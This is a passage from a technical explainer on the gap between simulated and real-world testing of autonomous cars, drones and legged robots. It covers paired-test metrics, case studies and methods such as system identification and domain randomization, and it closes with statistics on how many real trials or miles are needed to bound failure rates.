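Two straight parallel paths 0.3 m apart have a Fréchet distance of 0.3 m. If one path bulges at a single point to 1 m from the other, the distance rises to 1 m, because it depends on the largest gap. The order of the points also matters, so two cars that drive the same figure of eight in opposite directions can be far apart by this measure.

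The Fréchet distance ignores timing. A car that follows the right line but reaches the crossing two seconds late has a distance of zero, even though the delay may determine whether it hits someone. Fremont and colleagues therefore used the Skorokhod metric, which counts deviations in time as well as in space. Two runs are 1 apart if they differ only by a shift of one second or by one metre at a single point. The track runs were between 5 and 11 from their simulated copies, while the simulated copies were between 1 and 4 from one another, so the simulator's error was larger than its own run-to-run variation.

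The last comparison is between verdicts, which fall into four groups:

| | Real machine passes | Real machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated machine passes | Agreement | False confidence |
| Simulated machine fails | False alarm | Agreement |

A developer should report all four numbers, because a high rate of agreement can hide missed failures. Suppose 90 of 100 cases pass in both simulation and reality, and the other 10 pass in simulation but fail in reality. The simulator agrees with reality 90% of the time but misses all 10 real failures.

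When simulated and real results disagree, the developer can look for the cause by replacing one simulated component at a time, as in the construction-zone example.

### A model car tested in four ways

In their 2025 model-car experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues followed these steps with two kinds of driving software. The *modular* system worked in stages, finding obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path around them and following it. The *end-to-end* system was a single neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. They had trained it on nearly 180,000 images, including mirrored copies, from 50 laps of a real track.

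The researchers tested each system in pure simulation (software-in-the-loop), with the vehicle in the loop, in mixed reality and in a fully real setting. The easy layout had two obstacles on straight stretches, and the hard layout had one on a bend and another just after it. The last layout was in an unfamiliar room. They skipped the vehicle-in-the-loop test there because they expected the room to affect mainly perception. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

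| Layout and system | Real failures | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |
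| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

Every method gave the right answer on the easy layout, so a developer who tested only that layout would have found no fault with the simulator.

On the hard layout, the end-to-end results suggest that the simulated camera images caused the mismatch with real driving. Using a real car with simulated images made no difference, and the car still left the road less than halfway round the track in a typical run. With mixed reality, which used real images, all five runs succeeded, and the average Fréchet distance from the real paths fell from 3.55 m to 0.30 m. The network had been trained on real images, so the simulated ones differed from its training data.

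The modular system's results show why a developer should compare where and how failures happen, as well as how many there are. With the vehicle in the loop, the system failed twice in eight runs, which is closer to the real car's four failures than the simulator's zero. But it hit a different obstacle from the real car and left the road in a different place, so these were probably different failures. In mixed reality, it failed four times, with two collisions and two departures from the road, as in reality. The collisions happened at the same obstacle as the real ones, and the departures differed slightly in place and timing.

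### Giving the planner the true obstacle positions

Mixed reality reproduced the modular system's failures but didn't show what caused them. The system's perception stage normally passed a list of obstacle positions to its planning stage. The researchers found the cause by bypassing the perception stage and giving the planner the true positions, which motion-capture cameras around the track measured with an error of about half a millimetre.

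| Source of the obstacle positions | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own perception | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Motion-capture cameras | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The car stopped failing when the planner had the correct positions, although the car, track, planner and motors stayed the same. If the planner had been choosing bad paths, or the motors had been too slow to follow them, the failures should have continued. The fault therefore lay in the perception data the planner had been using. The researchers say that obstacles appeared too late in the real sensor data on this layout.

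When the planner had the obstacles' true positions, the average Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths also fell, from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The planner could then steer both cars along similar paths, even though the simulated car turned left too tightly.

The same substitution isn't possible with the end-to-end system, because its network never produces a list of obstacles to replace. A developer can still replace the images, as in the mixed-reality test, but this shows only that something in the images matters, not whether the network is reacting to the floor, the lighting or the lane markings.

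### How far the model-car results reach

The evidence is stronger for the end-to-end system than for the modular one. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, its four failures in 16 runs would still all occur in just one of the two settings about once in 13 times by chance. For the end-to-end system's five failures in ten runs, the chance would be one in 126. The simulator's false alarms on the hard layout are therefore well established, but the evidence that it misses real failures rests partly on the test with true obstacle positions.

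Mixed reality's exact match of 4 failures in 8 runs is also less precise than it looks, because that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The researchers also repeated the real runs until at least four had succeeded, so the number of real runs depended on the results.

The tests used only three layouts, with stationary obstacles and no other road users, so more runs on these layouts would not show what happens elsewhere. The car was toy-sized and lacked the suspension and weight distribution of a full-size one, and the simulator's images were not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect industrial simulators and full-size cars to have similar problems, though not necessarily to the same degree.

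Mixed reality also had an advantage here because little of the scene was virtual, but the virtual obstacles still did not line up perfectly with the real ones. The researchers measured their overlap in the camera image, where 1 means a perfect match. For a single obstacle, the overlap was 0.81 at 40 cm and 0.68 at 160 cm. For two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 to 0.29. A developer who wants to insert a virtual pedestrian 50 m in front of a full-size car would need to check the alignment at that distance.

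### An earlier study of damaged images

The 2021 study by Stocco and colleagues used an even simpler task. Three neural networks had to keep a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11 m track without obstacles. All three could do this in normal conditions, so the researchers damaged the camera images as the car drove. They used 19 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. This gave 285 pairs of simulated and real runs.

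Each failure received a score based on whether the car got back onto the track and how early it went wrong. The real and simulated cars scored the same in 58% of the pairs. The real car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car in 15%. Of the 86 settings chosen for analysis because the simulated car had passed, the real car failed in 25 (29%).

The simulator understated the effect of blur but, if anything, overstated the effect of adversarial attacks, in which someone calculates a faint pattern that makes a network steer the wrong way when added to every image. The score was the same in 20 of 36 pairs, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. The researchers suggest that clean, predictable simulated images are easier to attack.

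These were not strict paired tests, because the simulated and real cars ran different versions of each network, one trained on 30 simulated laps and the other on 30 real laps. Some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the simulator. Using the same network in both settings, as in the 2025 experiments, avoids this problem, but a network trained on real images may then do badly in the simulator because it has never seen simulated ones. A developer who intends to release a particular network has to accept this drawback and test that network in both settings.

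The study also offers a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat in reality. The researchers ran each network several times on the same image with some of its connections randomly switched off, and counted the network as uncertain if the steering angle varied a lot. Of the 86 passes, 42 had an uncertainty above their chosen threshold. Repeating only those 42 would have found 21 of the 25 real failures. The researchers had also tried using the car's position in its lane, without success, so the method needs checking on new data before anyone relies on it to skip real tests.

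### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

The track study by Fremont and colleagues is older still, but it tested a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The car turned right at a junction where a pedestrian started crossing in front of it, hesitated briefly and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

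Researchers simulated 1,294 versions of an encounter between a car and a pedestrian, and called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper was 2.1 m from its centre, so an unsafe run was not always a collision. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven versions by hand and repeated them on a test track in California, where about eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day making around 25 runs.

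| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track result therefore matched the simulated one in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%) of the versions that were unsafe in simulation and in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) of those that were safe. The first group was unsafe on the track about nine times as often as the second, so the simulator was good at identifying dangerous cases. In one version from the first group, the car hit the dummy. In the worst case of the simulator making a version look safer than it was, the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 m, while the real car came within 1.94 m.

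The first percentage depends heavily on the 2.5 m limit. With a limit of 2.2 m, the simulator would have flagged only one of the seven versions, and only one of that version's four track runs would have been unsafe. The match would have been 25% instead of 62.5%. Developers should therefore set the limit before the tests and report the distances as well as the verdicts.

The researchers also looked for the cause of each unsafe track run. In four of the six, the software kept switching between giving way and trying to pass. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the run that ended in a collision involved a perception failure: the software lost the pedestrian for at least a second. A better simulated sensor might help reproduce that collision, but not necessarily the other five unsafe runs.

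### Failures among the cases that passed

The two percentages from the track study illustrate why a developer must also check the cases that a simulator passes. Suppose a simulator flags 2% of 10,000 cases, 62.5% of the flagged cases are truly unsafe, and 93.3% of the passed cases are truly safe.

| Simulator's verdict | Cases | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 125 |
| Passed | 9,800 | 653 |
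| Total | 10,000 | 778 |

About 7.8% of all cases are then unsafe, almost four times as many as the simulator flagged. The simulator passed 653 of those 778 cases, or 84%, so a developer who fixed every flagged fault would still leave most of the danger in place. The simulator is usually right when it passes a case, but it passes so many that even a small error rate leaves more unsafe cases among them than among the flagged ones.

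This is only an illustration, because the track study can't support such an estimate. Of the 15 track runs of versions that had passed in simulation, ten used versions the researchers chose because they were close to failure, and the only unsafe run was one of those ten. Most cases that pass in simulation may be much safer. The researchers also left out some of the flagged versions because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

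The percentages are shares of runs, but the illustration uses them as shares of cases. The 15 runs came from only five versions, and three runs of one version provide less information about the simulator than single runs of three different versions would. The researchers also did not choose the pedestrian's timing to match how often people behave that way, so the simulated 2% is a share of the versions they created, not of the junctions a car would meet in a city.

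Even if the 15 runs had been a random sample, they would be too few. One failure in 15 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 32%. If everything else in the illustration stays the same, the simulator could have missed anywhere from 12% to 96% of the unsafe cases.

In this example, if more than one pass in 78 is wrong, the passed cases contain more failures than the flagged ones. To show with 95% confidence that the share of wrong passes is below one in 78, a developer would need to test 234 randomly chosen passes on the track and find them all safe. At the pace of the 2020 study, that would take eight people more than nine days for a single junction, so developers look for ways to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones.

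### What 235 studies measure

Few published studies report this kind of pass-or-fail comparison. Lambertenghi and colleagues' October 2026 mapping recorded what each of 235 studies of driving simulation measured. A study can appear in more than one row.

| What the researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
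| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Nothing specified | 23 |

Only eight of the 34 studies in the safety row report pass-or-fail results or how often the system had to hand over control. The others can still be useful, because 26 of the 34 report collision rates. But just three of the 235 studies cover all of the first four rows, and a researcher would need all four to trace an error from the sensor to the accident.

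The studies probably emphasize sensors for a practical reason. A researcher can compare simulated images with a public collection of real ones without a car, but comparing verdicts requires a real vehicle, a safe place to drive it and many repeated runs. Only 50 of the studies compared their results with physical experiments in which the scene, sensing and control were all real.

More realistic images are valuable, but they don't prove that a simulated test will give the right result. An error in an image matters only if it changes what the software detects, that changes how the car drives, and the new behaviour turns a pass into a failure. Each step needs separate evidence.

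The model-car experiments show that the effect of poor simulated images on a test's verdict can depend on the scenario. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated camera images scored only 0.21 against the real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. On the hard layout, where the obstacles left little room for error, the end-to-end network failed every run with the simulated images and passed every run with the mixed-reality ones. On the easy layout, it passed every run with both, although the images came from the same simulator and the same room.

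An image score also doesn't measure the realism of the rest of the simulation, such as the brakes or the other drivers. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a network may respond differently to real and simulated images that look alike.

Of the 103 studies in the mapping that try to reduce the reality gap without also measuring it, 15 contain no substantive test of whether their method worked. Outsiders often can't check the results, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other test material.

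Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired runs that give all four verdict counts and separate routine cases from those near the pass-or-fail boundary. Some companies may already have such data for their own vehicles. The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work in English on road vehicles, so it would exclude companies' unpublished tests and any tests of drones or service robots.

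## Reducing the mismatch, and what each method costs

Paired tests can show a developer where a simulator and a machine behave differently, but they don't fix the difference. Aljalbout and colleagues separate methods that make the simulator more like the world from methods that help the machine cope with the differences that remain. Most teams need both kinds. The easiest first step is to run the same software in both places, because a filter, speed limit or control rate that exists only on the real machine causes a mismatch that better simulated physics won't remove.

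### Fitting the simulator to the real machine

*System identification* means measuring a real machine to set the parameters of its simulated model. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a version for legged robots called PACE:

1. Hang the robot up so that its legs swing freely, and hold its body still.
2. Command all the joints to swing back and forth at a steadily rising rate for 20 to 60 seconds, and record their positions.
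3. Send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters.
4. Keep the parameters that fit best, generate new ones close to them, and repeat until the error stops falling.

For a robot with 12 joints, the program searches for 49 numbers. Each joint has an inertia, a damping, a friction and a position offset, and the whole robot has one delay. The error of each simulated copy is

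E = (1/k) Σ ‖q_real,i − q_sim,i‖²

where q is the list of joint positions at moment i and k is the number of moments.

The researchers tested the method on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 53 kg. They needed about 20 seconds of recordings, and the search took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. With a policy trained in a simulator without a motor model, the robot lost control within about three seconds, and a safety crane caught it. With a policy trained in the fitted simulator, the robot walked at an average of 0.85 m/s when the commanded speed was 1 m/s.

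The robot also used 32% less energy per metre, relative to its weight, than an earlier version of ANYmal. The better simulator may not account for all of that saving, because the two versions differed.

Sensor parameters also need fitting. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a racing drone whose flexible camera mount could shift in a crash. After a crash or repair, the team flew the drone round the track with one of their safer policies. A program then calculated where the gates should have appeared in the recorded images and adjusted the assumed camera angles until the calculated gates overlapped the recorded ones as closely as possible.

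A simulator that fits its data well can still make bad predictions outside the range of that data. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the real car had a delay of 0.35 s and a grip of 0.6. Suppose the developer doesn't know these values and measures only one stopping distance, from 15 m/s. At least two simulators fit that measurement perfectly.

| Values in the simulator | Stopping distance from 15 m/s | Stopping distance from 30 m/s |
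|---|---|---|
| Delay 0.35 s, grip 0.6 (correct) | 24.4 m | 87.0 m |
| Delay 0.7 s, grip 0.827 (wrong) | 24.4 m | 76.5 m |

The wrong simulator's stronger braking makes up for its longer delay at 15 m/s but not at 30 m/s. From 30 m/s, the real car would still be travelling at about 11 m/s where the simulator predicts it will stop. A second measurement at a different speed would have exposed the error.

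Bjelonic and colleagues had a similar problem with ANYmal's joints. Multiplying a joint's inertia, damping and controller strength by the same factor leaves its motion unchanged, so they took the controller's settings as known instead of fitting them. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) offers a more general remedy, which is to design test motions that separate the effects of different parameters.

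A fit can also fail because the model leaves something out. ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in the fitted simulator but only about 3 m/s in reality, where its battery could supply no more than 32 A. Swinging the legs gently in the air would not have revealed that limit.

Motor firmware can also change the fitted values. In a test of a single motor unit, switching on the built-in friction compensation made the unit behave as if its inertia were about 50% higher. A developer therefore has to measure the machine with the settings it will use in operation, and again as its joints wear.

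### Training across a range of simulators

Some quantities have no single true value to measure. Grip changes from floor to floor, and a battery's voltage falls during a run. *Domain randomization* means varying such parameters during training so that the policy tolerates a range of worlds. The training program looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_ξ∼p [ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is one set of simulator parameters, p is the distribution from which the program draws them, and J is the policy's expected total reward in a simulator with those parameters. E is the average over all the draws.

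The choice of p largely determines how much risk the machine takes. Suppose a delivery robot has to drive round a bend of radius r = 2 m and can't measure how slippery the floor is. It skids above a speed of √(μgr), which is 3.4 m/s at a grip of 0.6. It earns one point for each metre per second of speed if it gets round, and loses ten points if it skids. Every grip in the training range is equally likely.

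| Grip during training | Speed with the best average score | Result on a real floor with a grip of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 2.0 m/s | Safe, but 42% below the limit |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.1 m/s | Safe, and 9% below the limit |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 3.8 m/s | The robot skids |

With such a large penalty, the best choice is the highest speed that is safe on the most slippery floor in the range. The wide range makes the robot treat every floor as wet, and the last range leaves out the real floor.

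A good average can also hide failures. If the penalty for a skid is only one point, the best speed for the wide range rises to 2.2 m/s, and the robot skids in about 7% of the simulated worlds. A developer should look at the worst results as well as the average.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the same trade-off with two real racing drones. They estimated each drone's thrust, drag and motor response from manual flights, then trained policies while varying those values by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30%. Each policy made three 12-second flights through the gates of a figure-of-eight course. The table gives the averages for the larger drone.

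| Variation during training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality | Average real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 10 | 7.3 m/s |
| 10% | 58 | 46 | 8.7 m/s |
| 20% | 58 | 48 | 8.1 m/s |
| 30% | 48 | 42 | 7.0 m/s |

The policy trained without variation did best in simulation and by far the worst in reality. With more variation, the drone flew reliably but more slowly. The battery was full on the first flight and nearly empty on the third, yet the results of the three flights were close in all but the 0% row. External cameras tracked the drone's position, so the experiment didn't test its ability to locate itself.

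A policy trained for the larger drone with 30% variation crashed the smaller one in every simulated flight. Some of the smaller drone's properties, such as how strongly its motors could pitch it, were far outside the training range.

The suitable amount of variation differs between machines. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) recommends varying a small drone's mass, inertia, motors and thrust by 10 to 20%. With little or no variation, its drone still flew level but held its height less accurately. Bahnam and colleagues varied most parameters by 40 to 50% for most of their racing policies. Bjelonic and colleagues had measured ANYmal's dynamics, so they didn't vary them, but they did vary the ground and push the simulated robot.

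These results support the advice in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) to measure the important parameters first and then vary whatever remains uncertain. A team with recordings from the real machine can also fit the distribution p to those recordings. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses this method.

The team also has to choose which parameters to vary. Each extra one makes training harder, so it's better to vary only those that help. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera's position and the table's height helped a robot more than varying the background or the lighting. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports no clear benefit from varying the strength of the robot's motor controllers.

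Domain randomization fails when the simulator has no parameter for the property that differs in reality. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8 m tall humanoid in simulation, varying friction and body masses by up to 40%. The resulting policies walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but all of them fell on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Training had varied how slippery the ground was but not how soft, so a wider range of friction would probably not have helped.

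### Learning a correction from real measurements

When a simulator's equations leave something out, a developer can train a neural network to supply the difference. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) writes this as

f_real(s, a) ≈ f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)

where f_sim is the simulator's prediction of the next state after action a in state s, and g is the learned correction. To train g, the developer records the real machine, starts the simulator from each recorded state with the same action, and notes how far the prediction misses. The network learns to predict the miss, and the simulator adds it at every step.

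In a well-known early example from 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues corrected only the simulated motors. They trained a network to predict the torque that ANYmal's joints would actually produce in response to a command. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, this took about four minutes of recordings and required torque sensors in the joints.

PACE needs less data and doesn't need the sensors. Bjelonic and colleagues compared it with a newer version of the network that the robot's manufacturer had trained on more data. With the robot hanging in the air, the network's simulated joint was off by about 5 degrees, and PACE came closer to the real movement. But policies trained with either method produced the same average walking speed.

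Learned corrections also helped a drone named Swift beat human champions. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues describe how they trained it in simulation and added data from real flights. Swift estimated its position with a camera and motion sensors. The team measured the errors in these estimates with motion-capture cameras and built a model of them, so that the drone could train in simulation with similarly imperfect information. The drawback is that the measurements apply to one drone in one setting. Different lighting might cause different errors, and the team would have to measure again.

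Bahnam and colleagues developed the *MonoRace* drone without those measurements because the organisers of its 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned external tracking. They relied on wide randomization and the camera adjustment described above, and their drone beat three human world champions at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Its simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but its simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator didn't accurately reproduce errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. Those errors, which Swift's developers had measured for their own drone, caused some of the real crashes.

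Other successors are designed to learn more from ordinary recordings. Bjelonic and colleagues list methods from 2025 that model motors without torque sensors or use a humanoid's real movements to learn corrections to its commands.

Cha and colleagues used no real measurements. In half of the simulated worlds, they added a neural network with random settings that applied torques of up to 50 N·m to the joints, depending on what the robot was doing. They replaced it with a new random network at the start of each run, so the policy had to handle many kinds of unexplained force. All the policies trained this way crossed the gym mat.

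The same policies also performed best when the researchers added unexpected springs to the joints in simulation, but they averaged only 0.36 m/s at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. The policies trained with ordinary randomization made no progress.

A learned correction is least trustworthy in conditions the developer hasn't recorded, because the network had no data from them to learn from. Better predictions also don't guarantee better policies. Singh's retrained walking-robot simulators were more accurate, but most of the policies trained in them failed elsewhere. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting the size of the correction and testing the policy in a simulator without it.

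### Commanding speeds instead of motor thrusts

A policy can command a speed and let a conventional controller calculate the thrust. Suppose a real drone is 10% heavier than the simulated one. If the policy sends the thrust that made the simulated drone hover, the real drone accelerates downwards at 0.9 m/s² and drops 1.8 m in two seconds, unless the policy has learned to correct the descent. If the policy instead commands a vertical speed of zero, the flight controller measures the descent and adds thrust, so the policy doesn't have to account for the drone's weight.

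Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023), in *From Novice to Skilled*, divided the work in a similar way to help people fly an inspection drone. Their policy adjusted the pilot's joystick commands and left the motors to the flight controller. They trained it entirely in simulation, with simulated pilots, then used it unchanged on a real drone flown by 29 people.

| Task | Success without help | Success with help |
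|---|---|---|
| Landing | 16.7% | 95.6% |
| Inspection | 54.3% | 96.2% |

This is strong evidence that the complete system worked outside the simulator, but weaker evidence that the choice of command helped, because the researchers didn't compare it with a policy that controlled the motors. Training the vision software to treat crude and detailed images of the same scene alike probably helped, and the human pilots could correct mistakes.

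A speed controller needs an accurate estimate of the machine's speed, and poor satellite reception outdoors can make that estimate wrong. With an error of 0.5 m/s, a drone that is supposed to hover can drift 5 m in ten seconds while its controller measures a speed of zero. Speed commands also leave other mismatches in place. The drone that Coursey and colleagues flew outdoors used speed commands and still strayed much further off course than the simulated drone.

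The method can also reduce performance, because the conventional controller adds delay and may not use the motors' full power. Swift's policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates, as human racing pilots do. The *MonoRace* policy instead commanded each motor directly, 500 times a second. For an inspection or delivery drone, some loss of agility is usually acceptable.

### Rebuilt scenes and generated worlds

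The methods so far mostly correct how a machine moves. To correct what it sees, a developer can rebuild a real place from recordings. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several parts to this job:

- Shape: software compares images from many positions and calculates where each surface lies.
- Moving parts: the developer has to find out which things open, turn or slide, and how.
- Physics: each object needs a mass, a friction and other properties.
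- Appearance: a neural network or similar method learns to draw the scene from new positions.

Recordings show shape and appearance much better than physics. A full suitcase looks the same as an empty one. If nobody opens a cupboard during the recording, the way its door moves in the simulation is a guess. A rebuilt street can have every puddle in the right place but the grip of a dry road. In the earlier example, that error alone made a simulated car stop 4.8 m too early when braking from 15 m/s.

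The picture in a scene rebuilt from a recording can also be wrong. A car that drives down a street once doesn't record what is behind the parked vans, or how the street looks from the opposite lane. If the software under test swerves, the simulator has to generate parts of the view that were never recorded. Rebuilt scenes go out of date too, and won't include a crane that arrived after the recording.

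A neural network can generate a simulated world without a recording of each place. It takes recent images and the machine's next command, and produces the images that should follow. Waymo introduced a system of this kind, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Developers can use such systems to simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to record. But a network that has learned to produce plausible images can get weight or grip wrong and still produce images that look right.

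Measuring movement in the generated images is a useful check. A car that brakes from 15 m/s to a standstill in 10 m decelerates at 11.3 m/s². Tyres with a grip coefficient of 0.8 allow only 7.8 m/s². Few viewers would notice the difference, but a policy trained in that world could learn to brake too late.

A developer's video can show that a simulated world looks realistic, but not that it gives the same test results as the real one, and better images don't necessarily bring the results closer. Checking this requires paired tests, which run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. These tests are most convincing when people outside the company choose the scenarios and the developer must submit its simulated results before seeing the real ones. Without such a check, a claim of realism is best read as describing only how the simulation looks.

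Close inspection of individual runs can also reveal faults that a good-looking scene hides, such as the flying cans that Zhou and colleagues found.

### Training on real and simulated data together

Even a poor simulator can provide useful practice if the policy also learns from real examples. In mixed training, or co-training, the training program reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α L_real + (1 − α) L_sim

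L_real is the policy's error on real examples, L_sim is its error on simulated ones, and α sets how much the real examples count. The weight matters because there is usually far more simulated data than real data. With 50 hours of real driving and 950 simulated hours, a sample drawn evenly from all 1,000 hours is about 5% real. Setting α to 0.5 makes each real hour count 19 times as much as each simulated hour. If the real set is very small, this extra weight may lead the policy to memorize it.

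The survey *Physical AI* (2026) summarizes two experiments on robots that handle objects. In the first, Maddukuri and colleagues found that adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38% across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. The benefit remained with 400 real demonstrations.

In the second experiment, on pushing objects, adding simulated data multiplied the success rate by two to seven when real data were scarce. The improvement levelled off unless the researchers also collected more real data. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked better than training in simulation first and then on real data. Further training on real data after the mixed training didn't consistently help.

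These results are encouraging for a robot arm, where a person can demonstrate the task hundreds of times at little risk. They are harder to apply to emergencies, because nobody will collect 400 real recordings of a car narrowly missing a child. Developers may therefore have no real data with which to correct errors in the simulated examples of the most dangerous situations.

### Fine-tuning on the real machine

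Fine-tuning means training a policy further on the machine it will control. It is usually the last method to try, because the machine makes its mistakes in the real world. Learning from scratch this way would be far too slow. Ferede and colleagues trained each drone policy for 100 million steps of 0.01 seconds each, which would take a real drone more than 11 days of continuous flight.

A careful team limits how much the policy can change. It can freeze the original policy and train only a small, capped correction to its commands. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting with slow, gentle movements, because simulator errors affect them less. The team also needs soft obstacles or an empty test area, and a *runtime monitor* that can stop the machine.

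Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse at handling conditions that are missing from the new training data. A drone that trains for a week in calm weather may lose some of its ability to handle gusts. The team should therefore keep simulated gusts and emergencies in the training data, and repeat all the simulated tests after every change. It should also keep some real-world tests out of training, because a policy that succeeds on its practice course may have learned only that course.

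It is sometimes safer to use the new recordings to improve the simulator and then retrain the policy there, because the policy makes its mistakes in simulation. This takes longer than fine-tuning. Aljalbout and colleagues put this step at the end of their general recipe.

### Choosing a method for each mismatch

The table pairs common mismatches with the methods above. When the mismatch is in how pedestrians and other road users behave, the remedy is instead to repeat each test with simulated people who react more slowly or less helpfully.

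| Mismatch | Method to try first | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different filters, limits or control rates | Run the same software in both places | The simulator may still hide slow responses from the real computer |
| Wrong mass, inertia, joint friction or average delay | System identification | Two errors cancel out in the test but not at other speeds |
| Grip, load or battery voltage that varies during use | Domain randomization | The range leaves out the real value, or is so wide that the machine becomes timid |
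| Motor or airflow effects missing from the equations | Learned correction, or random forces during training | The machine enters conditions that the recordings or forces didn't cover |
| Thrust or weight errors in a machine that needn't be agile | Speed commands | The machine misjudges its own speed |
| Camera that has shifted on its mount | Refit its angles from recorded images | The camera shifts again |
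| Position estimates that are worse than in simulation | Measure the errors and add them to the simulator | A new place causes different errors |
| Unrealistic layout or appearance of a particular place | Scene reconstruction | The place changes, or the scene looks right but has the wrong physics |
| Rare scenes that nobody has recorded | Generated worlds, checked with paired tests where possible | Plausible images hide impossible movement |
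| Simulated images or contacts that differ from real ones in many small ways | Mixed training | Real examples are missing for the most dangerous cases |
| Small errors that remain after everything else | Careful fine-tuning | The policy gets worse in conditions it no longer practises |

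## Estimating the real failure rate from many simulated and few real trials

After reducing the mismatches it knows about, a developer still has to estimate how often the real machine will fail. Simulated runs are plentiful, but any error in the simulator biases the results. Real runs avoid this bias, but there are seldom enough of them. Statistical methods can combine the two, and they help more when the simulator predicts individual real results well.

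### What real trials can show alone

Suppose a delivery robot makes n independent trips without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trips without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails on fewer than 1% of trips. The same rule gave the 234 track tests in the pedestrian example, because 3/234 is one in 78.

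*Physical AI* calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials may still have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. The 3/n rule gives a lower limit of 85% because it puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side. If the robot sometimes fails, measuring its success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands.

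### Why mileage can't settle the question of fatal crashes

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet's death rate is no higher, its cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death.

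The easiest case is a fleet with no fatal crashes. A real fleet will eventually have one, and measuring its fatality rate, or showing that the rate is lower than that of human drivers, then takes far more miles.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
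| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving the miles in the last row would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed to detect the improvement in deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

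Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to drive the first 275 million miles. Fleets have since grown. Waymo's recall over flooded roads included 3,791 driving systems, and that many cars driving nonstop at the same speed would travel that distance in four months, but would still need more than ten years for 8.8 billion miles. Crashes and injuries are common enough that researchers can already compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers.

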